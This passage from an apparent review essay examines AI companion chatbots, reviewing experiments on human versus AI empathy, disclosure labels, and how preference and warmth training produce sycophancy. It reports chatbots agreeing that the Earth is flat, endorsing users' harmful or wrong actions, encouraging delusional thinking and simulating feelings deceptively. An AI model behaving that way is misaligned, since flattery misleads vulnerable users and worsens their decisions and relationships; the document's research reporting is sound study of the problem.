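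Both halves of this argument have problems. Peters accepts that people can't choose what to believe. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as conscious because it is more fun may therefore only be imagining that it is, which Peters counts as harmless. To blame her, a critic would have to show that she really believes it and has avoided the evidence. The interviews suggest that some people can feel understood and talk about their grief without believing that a chatbot cares. If the bereaved woman could too, a less irrational belief would give her the same benefit, and she would not meet Bortolotti's second condition. Peters could reply that the people interviewed may not have been as isolated as she is.

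If nobody knows whether chatbots are conscious, as Comșa argues, a user who suspects that hers might be is hardly irrational, but one who is certain goes beyond the evidence. None of this criticism applies to a user who says only that a chatbot understands what she writes, because understanding text doesn't require consciousness.

Peters notes that the more a company makes its product seem conscious, the harder it is for users to reach a more accurate belief about it. This excuses the users and increases the company's responsibility. For example, a company that trains its chatbot to write "that breaks my heart" is in a poor position to blame a lonely customer for believing it.

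### What a reminder can correct

Some laws now require companion apps to remind users that they are not talking to a human. A reminder clearly helps anyone who thinks that a person is typing the replies. Zaman and Hale write that people also tend to lose the impression of a humanlike partner when they learn from the start that it is an AI, but they cite no study for this.

Most people who confide in chatbots know that they are talking to a program. Cao and colleagues conclude that reminding users of the difference between AI and human empathy is unlikely to protect their privacy adequately, since the people they interviewed understood the difference and disclosed sensitive things anyway. The inference is reasonable, but they didn't test any reminders. Bhat and Long cite similar evidence from middle school students, who called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that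 it was artificial.

If a man thinks his chatbot loves him, a notice meant to change his mind would have to state that nobody has good evidence that the chatbot feels anything, and probably also explain how it can write such convincing declarations of love. Even that may not be enough. According to Bhat and Long, people's informal theories about how a system works are hard to change once formed, and disclosures and fine print rarely correct them.

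Users are often right to believe that a chatbot has understood their message, so a reminder shouldn't deny it. It would be more useful to warn them where its understanding is likely to fail, for instance when they have described only one side of a quarrel. Users who assume that a sympathetic chatbot keeps secrets better should be told plainly who can read the conversation and how long the company keeps it.

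Notices can't be expected to end users' habit of responding socially to chatbots, because the habit never depended on a false belief, but they might interrupt it briefly by making users pay attention. Research on computers as social partners suggests that people respond socially to a machine when they see it as the source of the words and not just as a channel for someone else's. A notice that named the company behind the chatbot might therefore work better than one that only mentioned AI, though this is a guess.

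Reminders that a chatbot is only a program could also backfire. The man who told ChatGPT more for that very reason might tell it even more if reminded. To test this, researchers could randomly assign users to see no reminder, a standard one, or one that explained what is known about whether the chatbot has feelings and what happens to users' data. After several weeks, the researchers could compare what users in each group believed, how much they had disclosed and whether they had come to depend on the chatbot.

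## Whether comfort survives knowing that it comes from a machine

Most people who confide in a chatbot know that it is one, so the comfort that matters is what they still feel with that knowledge. Researchers usually measure this by showing people a sympathetic message and asking how empathic it is or how it makes them feel.

Researchers vary the real author of a message and its label separately, so some readers get a false label. If they only compared a message marked "human" with a different one marked "AI", they couldn't tell whether readers preferred the human's message because it was better written or because they had marked the other down for its label. The author effect is the change in ratings when a chatbot wrote the words instead of a person and the label stays the same. The label effect is the change in ratings when only the label differs. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion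 Relationship* (2026) describes the author effect as a judgement about the response and the label effect as a judgement about where it came from, so the two can point in opposite directions without contradiction.

### Doctors on an internet forum

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment, in which a chatbot answered 195 questions that physicians had already answered for strangers on a Reddit forum. Health professionals who didn't know which answer was which preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 45.1% of its answers as empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians', according to Healthcare Economist's *AI outperforms physicians in answering patient's questions* (2023). The chatbot's answers were also much longer, and no patients rated the answers.

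Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, reused 65 of the questions with 1,454 American adults. Each adult read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. The chatbot's replies averaged 3.25 and the physicians' 2.60. Ruben and colleagues also varied what they told people about the author:

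| | Readers thought a physician wrote it | Readers thought a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Readers rated replies labelled as a chatbot's about 0.3 points lower, whoever had written them. They rated replies that a chatbot had actually written about one point higher than physicians' replies. When both were labelled correctly, the chatbot's replies still scored 0.72 points higher. The highest ratings went to chatbot replies that readers attributed to a physician, which is awkward for anyone who wants health services to be open about using AI.

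These sizes are rough. The overall chatbot average of 3.25 is lower than both figures in the chatbot row, which is impossible if they summarize the same ratings. The final sample also contains twice as many people who thought a physician wrote the reply as people who thought a chatbot did. Ruben and colleagues dropped anyone who misremembered the label, and many of them had probably seen the chatbot label without registering it.

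Research assistants who didn't know who had written each reply found more reassurance and more validation of feelings in the chatbot's replies, and found that the physicians sounded far more rushed. One frightened 28-year-old had read that people with an untreated narrowing of the aorta live to 35 on average. The chatbot wrote that it was understandable to feel anxious, and suggested seeing a cardiologist and perhaps a mental health professional. The physician wrote "YOU are not a statistic" and explained why this person's chances were probably better than the average. Some frightened people would surely take more comfort from the physician's reply, because it addressed what the person was afraid of.

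Ruben and colleagues left out replies that asked for further information because each participant saw only one exchange. But asking questions is a large part of good listening. The study helps defenders of simulated empathy, because the chatbot kept its lead even when replies were honestly labelled, though it was being compared with busy strangers.

### Crisis-line volunteers

A fairer comparison would be with people trained to comfort others. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a human. In two of the experiments, the human replies came from Toronto crisis-line volunteers.

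When readers didn't know who had written each reply, they rated GPT-4's replies 0.83 points more compassionate than the volunteers' on a five-point scale. When the replies were correctly labeled, the lead fell to 0.38. Readers preferred the AI's reply 74% of the time without labels and 62% with them. In the last experiment, every reply was correctly labeled, and the AI still scored higher for understanding, validation and caring, with the largest gap for caring. These readers were rating how much care the text expressed, which they could do without believing that GPT-4 cared.

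But crisis-line volunteers train for telephone calls, in which they can ask what has happened and hear the caller's voice. Here they wrote a single reply to a description, and nobody was waiting for it. In an additional comparison, readers rated their replies no more compassionate than those of untrained people whom the researchers had picked for writing well, so the test probably missed much of what the training teaches. The readers were also judging comfort meant for someone else.

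### A formula that people like

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, offer an explanation for the high ratings. They divided supportive writing into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling, giving advice or describing a similar experience, and marked where each one occurred in thousands of replies to Reddit posts. Human replies varied more than AI replies, which mostly followed one pattern. The AI replies restated the problem and validated the feeling, sometimes added a line of sympathy or encouragement, and then gave advice and information. A fuller version of this template fitted 83% to 90% of AI replies in the main samples and 60% to 83% in a sample the researchers had held back.

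In the smaller of the two studies, three models almost never asked a question or offered to help, and never described an experience of their own. In the larger study, 68% of the top-rated human comments described one. Any such description from a chatbot would be false, so it has to leave out something that people often use to console one another. Readers of single messages evidently don't miss it much, but someone who confides in a chatbot every evening can also notice that its messages follow the same pattern.

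Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, compares the AI's success to the "wisdom of the crowd", in which the average of many people's guesses beats most individual guesses. A model trained on millions of attempts at consolation smooths out the clumsy ones, which would explain why it does better than a typical stranger. Someone who knew your father could still console you better after his death. Thornton also compares AI empathy to a placebo, and suggests that even clear benefits may not justify using it.

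There is now little doubt about the author effect. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments, and Gueorguieva and colleagues cite its pooled estimate, in which all 19 results favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, an AI reply picked at random would outscore a human one about 65% of the time. Inzlicht and Perry, who disagree about the value of simulated empathy, both helped write the review. It also accepts that people rate a text lower when they think it came from AI and that they tend to prefer human empathy. The two sides now disagree mainly about what these results mean.

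### How much the label takes away

Perry, who argues that empathy means more when it requires something of the giver, led the largest set of experiments on the label effect. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In the basic version, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and read a reply written by an AI. Those who were told that another participant had written it found it more empathic and supportive than the rest did, and it left them with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. This is better evidence about comfort than bystanders' ratings, because the participants were reading about their own lives.

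The effect was moderate, at 0.34 standard deviations in the first study. About 60% of the time, someone who thought a person had written the reply would rate it higher than someone who thought an AI had written it. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with 272 people and a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers rated the reply's empathy at 9.15 out of 10 when they thought it came from a person and 8.46 when they thought it came from an AI.

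Both studies found a loss, as Perry's argument implies. But people who rate a machine's sympathy 8.46 out of 10 don't find it worthless, so the result also supports Inzlicht's side. Participants may give any polite reply a high score, though, and neither comparison included a plain, unsympathetic reply as a baseline, so the scores don't show that more than 90% of the comfort survives.

Whether a reply is labeled as human or AI matters more for some kinds of sympathy than others. In one study, Rubin and colleagues had the AI stress either understanding the person's feelings, sharing them or caring about the person. Replies that stressed understanding got almost the same ratings under either label, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* Replies that stressed sharing or caring did better when readers thought a person had written them.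 Similarly, the people Cao and colleagues interviewed credited chatbots with understanding but not with care. These findings suggest that "That sounds exhausting" loses less than "my heart aches for you" when the reader knows a machine wrote it, so a company that stops its chatbot from claiming feelings may give up little.

Montemayor and colleagues suspected that patients benefit from empathy because they feel that someone is worried about them. These results partly support that explanation, since the loss was concentrated where it predicts. The results also count against the stronger claim that little of the benefit remains without that belief.

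### Suspecting that a friend used AI

The label effect can also reduce comfort between people. Among participants who thought that a person had written to them, those who suspected AI help found the reply less empathic. Perry therefore warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow". A widow who gets a beautifully phrased letter from her nephew may wonder whether AI helped him write it, and take less comfort from it even if he wrote it himself.

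Nobody had told these participants to suspect anything, so a disappointing reply could have led them to suspect a machine, rather than the reverse. Zhao looked for the same penalty and found only a weak trend, which could have been chance. Zhao's much smaller sample may explain this, but people may also be getting used to one another's use of AI. *Empathy as a predictive signal* ties the value of empathy to the commitment it promises, which implies that the penalty should last only as long as people see help from AI as a sign of less commitment.

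### Experiments that disagree

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found little sign that labelling advice as AI-written affected how people rated it. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice to someone facing a break-up. GPT-4's advice scored higher than people's for overall quality (4.02 against 3.58 out of 5), for recognizing feelings and for wanting to help, but not for seeming to share the feelings. Ratings were slightly lower when the advice was labelled as AI-written, but the difference did not pass the strict statistical test they had set.

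The study used the advice that earlier readers had thought most human, and GPT-4 had written its share under instructions to sound like a person, so the label may not have been very convincing. The raters also had no stake in the advice, since the problems were strangers', and could concentrate on the wording. Someone who has just written about her own break-up may care more about who read it.

In other experiments, the AI's lead disappeared or reversed when people knew the source. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation of their own and read a reply to it. AI replies made people feel more heard overall, but when the replies were correctly labeled, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans, as Ovsyannikova and colleagues note. In *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, Dolan (2026) describes a study by Samridhi Pareek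 and Gagan Jain in which 84 trainee psychologists rated excerpts from therapy. The trainees rated the AI's excerpts higher when they didn't know the source, but rated the human therapists' excerpts much higher when they did.

Pareek and Jain's result deserves less weight than the others. They used only three excerpts of each kind. They also revealed the true sources last, after deliberately swapping the labels in an earlier phase, so the trainees had reason to think hard about who had written what. Trainee therapists also have an interest in therapists being better. With true labels, then, AI replies have variously been judged better than, equal to and worse than human replies, depending partly on who wrote the human replies and who did the judging.

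### What people choose

In most of these studies, the researchers decided whether each participant received sympathy from a person or a chatbot. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose, and always told them the truth about the source.

In the first study, participants imagined 20 painful situations. In one, you go to your parents' house to finally tell your father how much you care about him, and learn that he has died in his sleep. Participants then drew a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI" and rated it. The next two studies changed first the participants, then the replies. In the fourth, people described six good and bad situations from their own lives and chose a human or AI source for each reply. The researchers later showed them replies to up to two of these situations,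 one from each source they had chosen.

| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Share of choices that went to a human | AI's lead on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults online | Five student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | The same five | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | Crisis responders and people picked for writing well | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 148 adults online, with their own situations | Online participants, one for each person | 58.4% | 0.26 |

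The first row shows the lead in overall quality of the reply, and the other rows show the lead in empathy. People also said the AI's replies made them feel more heard. Wenger and colleagues call this combination the "AI empathy choice paradox".

These results give each side some support. Perry's side predicted that people would want a human, and in all four studies they did. Inzlicht's side predicted that the words would comfort people even when they knew a machine had written them, and the ratings support this. But the preference for humans was mild. A 57% share means that people chose the human deck 11 or 12 times out of 20, and curiosity about both decks may have moved the figure closer to half. In the fourth study, about a quarter of people chose AI for most of their own situations. All the replies in that study were delayed, which removed the chatbot's advantage of answering at once.

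People rated an AI reply only when they had asked for one, which they may have done in situations where they expected it to help. In the fourth study, anyone who chose a human all six times never saw an AI reply, so the comparison leaves out the people most averse to a machine's sympathy. The AI's lead would probably have been smaller if everyone had rated its replies.

The results on effort give Perry mixed support. People felt more heard when they thought a reply had taken more effort, and in two of the studies this connection was clearly stronger for human replies. Yet they thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. Wenger and colleagues suggest that they may have been judging how much effort a person would have needed to write the text. If they instead believed that the machine had tried hard, they were mistaken, and part of their comfort rested on that mistake.

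Rubin and colleagues tested the preference for humans by offering people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. Many chose to wait, mostly because they expected a person to understand and care more. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that some said they would wait up to two years. The length of the wait made no difference to the results, which suggests that participants weren't treating it as a real drawback, though someone awake at one in the morning would feel it much more.

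Some people chose to wait for a human even when that person would read their story but not reply, so better wording can't explain their choice. The choice fits Kreitmair's claim that people want recognition from someone whose attention counts. It also makes the paradox less puzzling, because a person can think the chatbot writes better and still want somebody to know what happened.

### Conversations and friends

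People who confide in a chatbot rarely stop after one message. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a conversation, with 492 German students. Each student and a partner took turns answering increasingly personal questions. The student then rated how close they felt on a nine-point scale by choosing a picture of two overlapping circles. The partner's answers had been prepared in advance, some taken from real students and others from characters that a language model had invented.

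When everyone thought their partner was human, the personal questions brought people closer to the AI's invented characters (4.48) than to the real students (3.85). The characters revealed more about themselves, which was easy because the details were made up. Telling people that their partner was an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, but closeness still rose by about a point during those exchanges. The paper's full title includes the claim that AI does better "only when labelled as human", which is too strong because the test of whether the label changed the AI's lead was inconclusive.

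Ovsyannikova and colleagues mention an experiment in which people had a real 25-minute conversation, and those who talked about their feelings benefited equally whether they thought their partner was a chatbot or a person. That result supports the defenders, though some of the benefit may come from putting a problem into words, whoever is listening.

Averages hide differences among people who know they are talking to a chatbot. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a small study of a chatbot that helps people rethink stressful events, one participant wrote that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying". Another knew it was a program but still felt that it was trying to understand.

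Han and colleagues describe a review of 15 comparisons between AI and health professionals, most of which used only text. Many relied on people standing in for the patient and on unvalidated questionnaires. The experiments on everyday troubles are also limited because their human writers were strangers, often paid, who would never hear how things turned out. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how a chatbot compares with someone the person already has a relationship with. They add that a companion app may mean more to someone who has used it for months.

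Researchers could randomly assign people with a real problem to take it to either a friend or a chatbot, then ask them the next day how they felt and what they had done about it. They would need different questions from the ones in these studies, because a friend's text saying "Oh no. Coming over now" doesn't paraphrase or validate anything and would probably score badly compared with three well-written paragraphs.

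## Whether a chatbot can judge as a good confidant must

A reply can comfort someone and still give bad advice, and ratings of how empathic it sounds won't show this. Suppose Carol tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister Jean. Jean had promised to bring the cake to their mother's eightieth birthday lunch, but texted that morning that she "couldn't face it". Carol, who had cooked for fourteen people, told the whole table that Jean only turns up when there is money in it. An aunt repeated this to Jean, who has not answered Carol's last four messages. Carol now wants help writing a fifth that tells Jean what the family really thinks of her.

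The chatbot could write that Carol has held the family together for years and has every right to be furious, and then draft a polished message to Jean. Carol would probably rate that reply as very empathetic, but sending the message could end what is left of her relationship with her sister.

### What judgement adds to sympathy

A sensible friend would notice that Carol never says what Jean couldn't face. It may have been Carol, a room full of relatives, or getting out of bed. Carol also suddenly brings up money, which suggests the sisters were at odds long before the lunch.

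The friend would ask about these things before giving advice. She would also ask what Carol wants, because if Carol wants Jean back, a fifth angry message is unlikely to help. But questions can annoy someone who is upset, and Carol may need to complain for ten minutes before she can answer any.

At some point the friend would disagree with Carol. Jean let everyone down, but Carol's remark was cruel, and she made it in front of the family. The friend would also remember that she has heard only Carol's version. She can't check it, but she can avoid judging Jean's motives, because nothing Carol has said shows whether Jean is selfish or ill.

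Jean is probably silent just because she is angry. But she said she couldn't face a family lunch, and if nobody else has heard from her since, somebody should knock on her door today. The aunt could go and leave the quarrel for later.

A friend who raised every possible danger would be exhausting, and one who only asked questions would not help. Much of good judgement is choosing what to raise first, and two wise people might choose differently.

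None of this obviously requires feelings, and nearly all of it shows in the text of a reply, so researchers can test whether chatbots do it. Current models can do much of it when asked. If Carol asked how Jean might describe the lunch, a good model would give her a plausible account. But someone as angry as Carol is unlikely to ask, so what the chatbot writes when she doesn't ask matters more.

### How preference training rewards agreement

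Preference training pushes chatbots towards the reply that takes Carol's side, because raters judge how a reply reads and not its consequences. Suppose raters compare that flattering reply with one that asks what Jean couldn't face and calls the remark at lunch unfair, and 60% prefer the flattering one.

That is a mild preference, with odds of 1.5 to 1, but training can greatly enlarge it. How much depends on β, which sets how strongly training penalizes straying from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to write either reply, the fully trained model's odds in the standard mathematical treatment are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, that is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model would take Carol's side about 98% of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the other reply.

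These numbers are invented, and real training never quite reaches the mathematical ideal. But they show how a company can end up with a sycophantic chatbot even when nobody there wants one and no rater made a foolish choice. In a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of such training signals.

Commercial pressure can worsen the problem after release. If Carol returns more often to a chatbot that agrees with her, a company that measures success by return visits will count the agreement as an improvement. The company can counteract this by telling raters to mark down flattery, or having experienced counsellors write the replies the model learns from. But it has to choose to do this, because Carol's satisfaction alone won't show that anything is wrong.

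### What happens when developers train for warmth

Sycophancy can also appear without any raters. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies from 1,617 real conversations with people. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers told GPT-4o to keep every fact unchanged while validating the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies.

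The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine before and after training them for warmth. The original models answered between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test. The training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions.

The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the same questions. In one of their examples, a user writes that everything is getting them down and that they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one is sorry to hear it and agrees that the Earth is flat. The gap between the warm and the original models depended on what the user had added:

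| What the user wrote | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question, with admiration for or deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| The question, with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question, with a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, with a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

People who confide in a chatbot often write messages like those in the last row. Carol is upset, and she has a theory about Jean that may be wrong.

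The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, which must describe the worse combinations of model and question, because the averages are mostly lower. Even so, several checks support the conclusion that warmth was the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style, and these did about as well as the original models or better. Shorter replies explained little of the difference. Apart from the smallest model, the warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all of them refused harmful requests about as often. A company that ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

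Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. This matters because many companion apps consist of another developer's model with added instructions.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Models learn from human writing, in which people who are being kind often soften or omit the truth, so training a model to write more kindly may also make it more evasive. Raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training, and the new training then amplified that preference. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

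All five models date from 2024, and questions with a checkable answer are very different from personal questions, such as one about a sister. Ibrahim and colleagues mention early evidence that the warm models also affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice. They don't claim that every method of making a model warm has this drawback. A skilled therapist can be warm while contradicting a client, and they suggest training models on examples of such disagreement. Their results show that a developer who trains for warmth alone can't assume that the model's judgement will stay the same.

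### Advice about other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied messages much more like Carol's. They looked at how often chatbots endorse what a user has done and how that endorsement affects the user.

For the first part, they gave 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama, three sets of messages. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. In the second set, the models endorsed 47% of statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The third set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the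 poster in 51% of them.

In an example reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to have hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer was that the lack of bins meant visitors were expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

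For the general requests and the harmful statements, the researchers left out replies that neither endorsed nor criticized the action, which were the majority. A typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set. The human figure for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts on which the community had sided against the author. The people voting were also strangers with no friendship to protect. Carol's real friends would probably side with her more often, so critics of chatbots would have a weaker case if they compared chatbots with friends instead.

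In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to Meng's letter, Cheng's team accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

The models are now old, so the 51% is weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. The second part should stay relevant for longer because it is about people. In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, some participants received replies that endorsed their behaviour and others received replies that criticized it. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

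| | How far "in the right" people felt after endorsement, compared with criticism | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm and neutral replies | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Making amends meant apologizing, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. The 10% drop in the live chat was about half a point on the seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsing ones. Endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be why participants who read them were less inclined to make amends.

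The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. A chatbot that criticizes everyone shows no more judgement than one that flatters everyone, and it could leave a woman whose partner bullies her worse off by urging her to make amends.

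Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted their source more. In the experiments that reported a percentage, they were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. Many called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". This fits the account of preference training, since the choices of people like these train the next model. Perry, who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that the flattery "makes us feel good".

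People trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced their view of the conflict just as much. So reminding Carol that she is talking to a program is unlikely to protect her from its opinion of Jean. Whether the tone was warm or neutral also made no clear difference to people's sense of being right. Together with the work of Ibrahim and colleagues, this suggests that people are misled by the agreement that training for warm wording can bring, rather than by the wording itself. A company could keep the friendly tone if it made sure the model still disagreed when it should.

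### Tests against professional standards

Researchers have also compared chatbots with the standards that counsellors and therapists must meet, and early results were poor. In *The Illusion of Empathy?* (2024), Andrea Cuadra and colleagues had chatbots converse with or about people of 65 identities. The chatbots could display empathy, but they judged some identities and encouraged others tied to harmful ideologies, such as Nazism. They also did worse than people at interpreting and exploring a user's experience, the skill a friend would use on Jean's "couldn't face it".

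In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) used medical guidance to work out what good therapy requires, then tested models such as GPT-4o. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and gave inappropriate replies to some common and critical problems. For example, they encouraged delusional thinking, which the researchers attributed to sycophancy. Models that were newer and larger at the time had the same faults.

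Both faults could do damage in an ordinary quarrel. If Carol mentioned that Jean had once been in a psychiatric hospital, a chatbot that stigmatizes mental illness might advise her to keep her distance. Sycophancy is the same fault whether the user is describing a delusion or a quarrel with a sister, but a user with delusions has more to lose. If a patient says the neighbours are sending signals through the wall, a therapist has to take the fear seriously without confirming that the signals are real. A model that habitually agrees with users will tend to confirm them.

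*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month study with three licensed psychologists and seven trained peer counsellors. The team examined 137 sessions in which a language model acted as the counsellor. In 110 of these, the peer counsellors themselves brought problems to the model, and the other 27 were simulations. The team identified 15 kinds of ethical violation under five themes. One theme was a lack of understanding of context, as when the model ignored a person's circumstances and gave generic advice. According to Brown University's *New study* (2025), the violations also included mishandling crises and reinforcing users' negative beliefs about themselves and other people.

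Another of the violations is "deceptive empathy", or creating a false sense of empathy with the user. It doesn't belong with the others, such as generic advice and a mishandled crisis, which are failures of judgement that a better model could avoid. Whether simulated empathy deceives a user depends on what she believes, and a panel of clinicians can't tell that from a transcript.

The team also noticed that people who knew enough to correct the model got better help from it. Someone who has had therapy can tell a chatbot that it is lecturing her, but someone who has never spoken to a counsellor may assume that this is what counselling is like. She is also the most likely to have no source of help other than the chatbot.

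The 137 sessions show what can go wrong but not how often. The tests used models that companies have since replaced, so they are better evidence of what to look for than of how present products behave. A confidant is also not a therapist, and some of what a psychologist would mark down is normal between friends. No professional code bars Carol's friend from giving her opinion of Jean.

### What the makers report

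Most of the figures for more recent models come from the companies that make them. The first detailed ones are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI define good and bad replies, write ideal answers and grade the results. OpenAI then compared an updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, with older models.

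| Conversations about | Weekly users who showed signs of this | Test replies that met OpenAI's standard, before and after the update | Reduction in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

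Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is many people because the service is so large. Out of every million people who used it in a week, about 1,500 wrote something that explicitly indicated suicidal plans or intent. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect, so these are rough estimates, and the same person can appear in more than one row.

The 27% result means that the company had released a model that failed most of the company's own difficult test conversations about mental health emergencies, and that it was able to fix much of this within about two months once it tried. Because the tests were deliberately difficult, the result doesn't mean that ChatGPT had mishandled most conversations with people in such an emergency. The clinicians saw a smaller improvement than the automatic grader did, which may be partly because they compared the update with a different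 older model.

OpenAI also published a sample exchange in which a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT's reply acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers ways to calm down and suggests talking to a doctor or someone they trust. OpenAI would have picked a good example, but it still shows that a chatbot can contradict a distressed person kindly, which the warm models in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues often failed to do.

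By 2026 OpenAI was testing its models in long simulated conversations, in which a second program plays a troubled user and adapts to each reply. This is a better test than a single message. The warehouse manager typed for forty minutes, and a model might respond well to his first message and badly to his thirtieth. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports the share of replies that broke none of the company's safety rules:

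| Simulated conversations about | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The August model was clearly worse on self-harm than the one it replaced. About one in ten of its replies broke a rule, compared with one in thirty before. OpenAI released it anyway, and says it saw no such decline when it tried the model with real users. Both results can be true, since the simulated users are meant to provoke failures. OpenAI has described some of its tests, which plant bad replies from older models in the conversation, as close to a "worst case". The decline still shows that a new model isn't always safer on this subject.

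OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports significant gains on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. A good listener often has to recognize danger from several remarks taken together. The manager might mention a sleepless week, then a drawer he has tidied, then that his sister can have the dog. In May, OpenAI called recognizing such slow-building risk "a difficult, long-term challenge".

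Anthropic's Claude models have had similar ups and downs. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had become worse in some ways at responding to people who discussed suicide and self-harm. It addressed most of these problems by changing the instructions that its own Claude app gives the model, while it worked on the training. In July it found that Claude Opus 5 handled long conversations about as well as the previous model, though some replies were too long and detailed. Anthropic described the results for a later model, Mythos 5.1, as "mixed".

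Fixing a model through written instructions protects only people who use the company's own app. In Anthropic's tests, the model handled harmful requests better with its safety instructions than without them, so a business that builds a companion app on the same model can't rely on the Claude app's scores and has to run its own tests.

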